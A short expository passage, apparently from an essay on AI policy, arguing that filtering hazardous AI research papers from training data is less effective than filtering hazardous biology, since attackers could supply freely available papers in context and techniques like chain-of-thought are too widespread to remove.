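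Filtering a hazardous AI paper out of training data would probably work less well than filtering out hazardous biology. Developers can filter the data only for future models, and all the main developers would have to do it. An attacker who wanted to restore the knowledge would not need an expensive dataset if the paper and its code were free to download. They might not even need to fine-tune the model, since they could give it the paper to read, as researchers did with the agents in PaperBench. A technique like chain-of-thought prompting also appears in so many examples of ordinary reasoning that a developer could hardly remove it without making the model worse at many other tasks.
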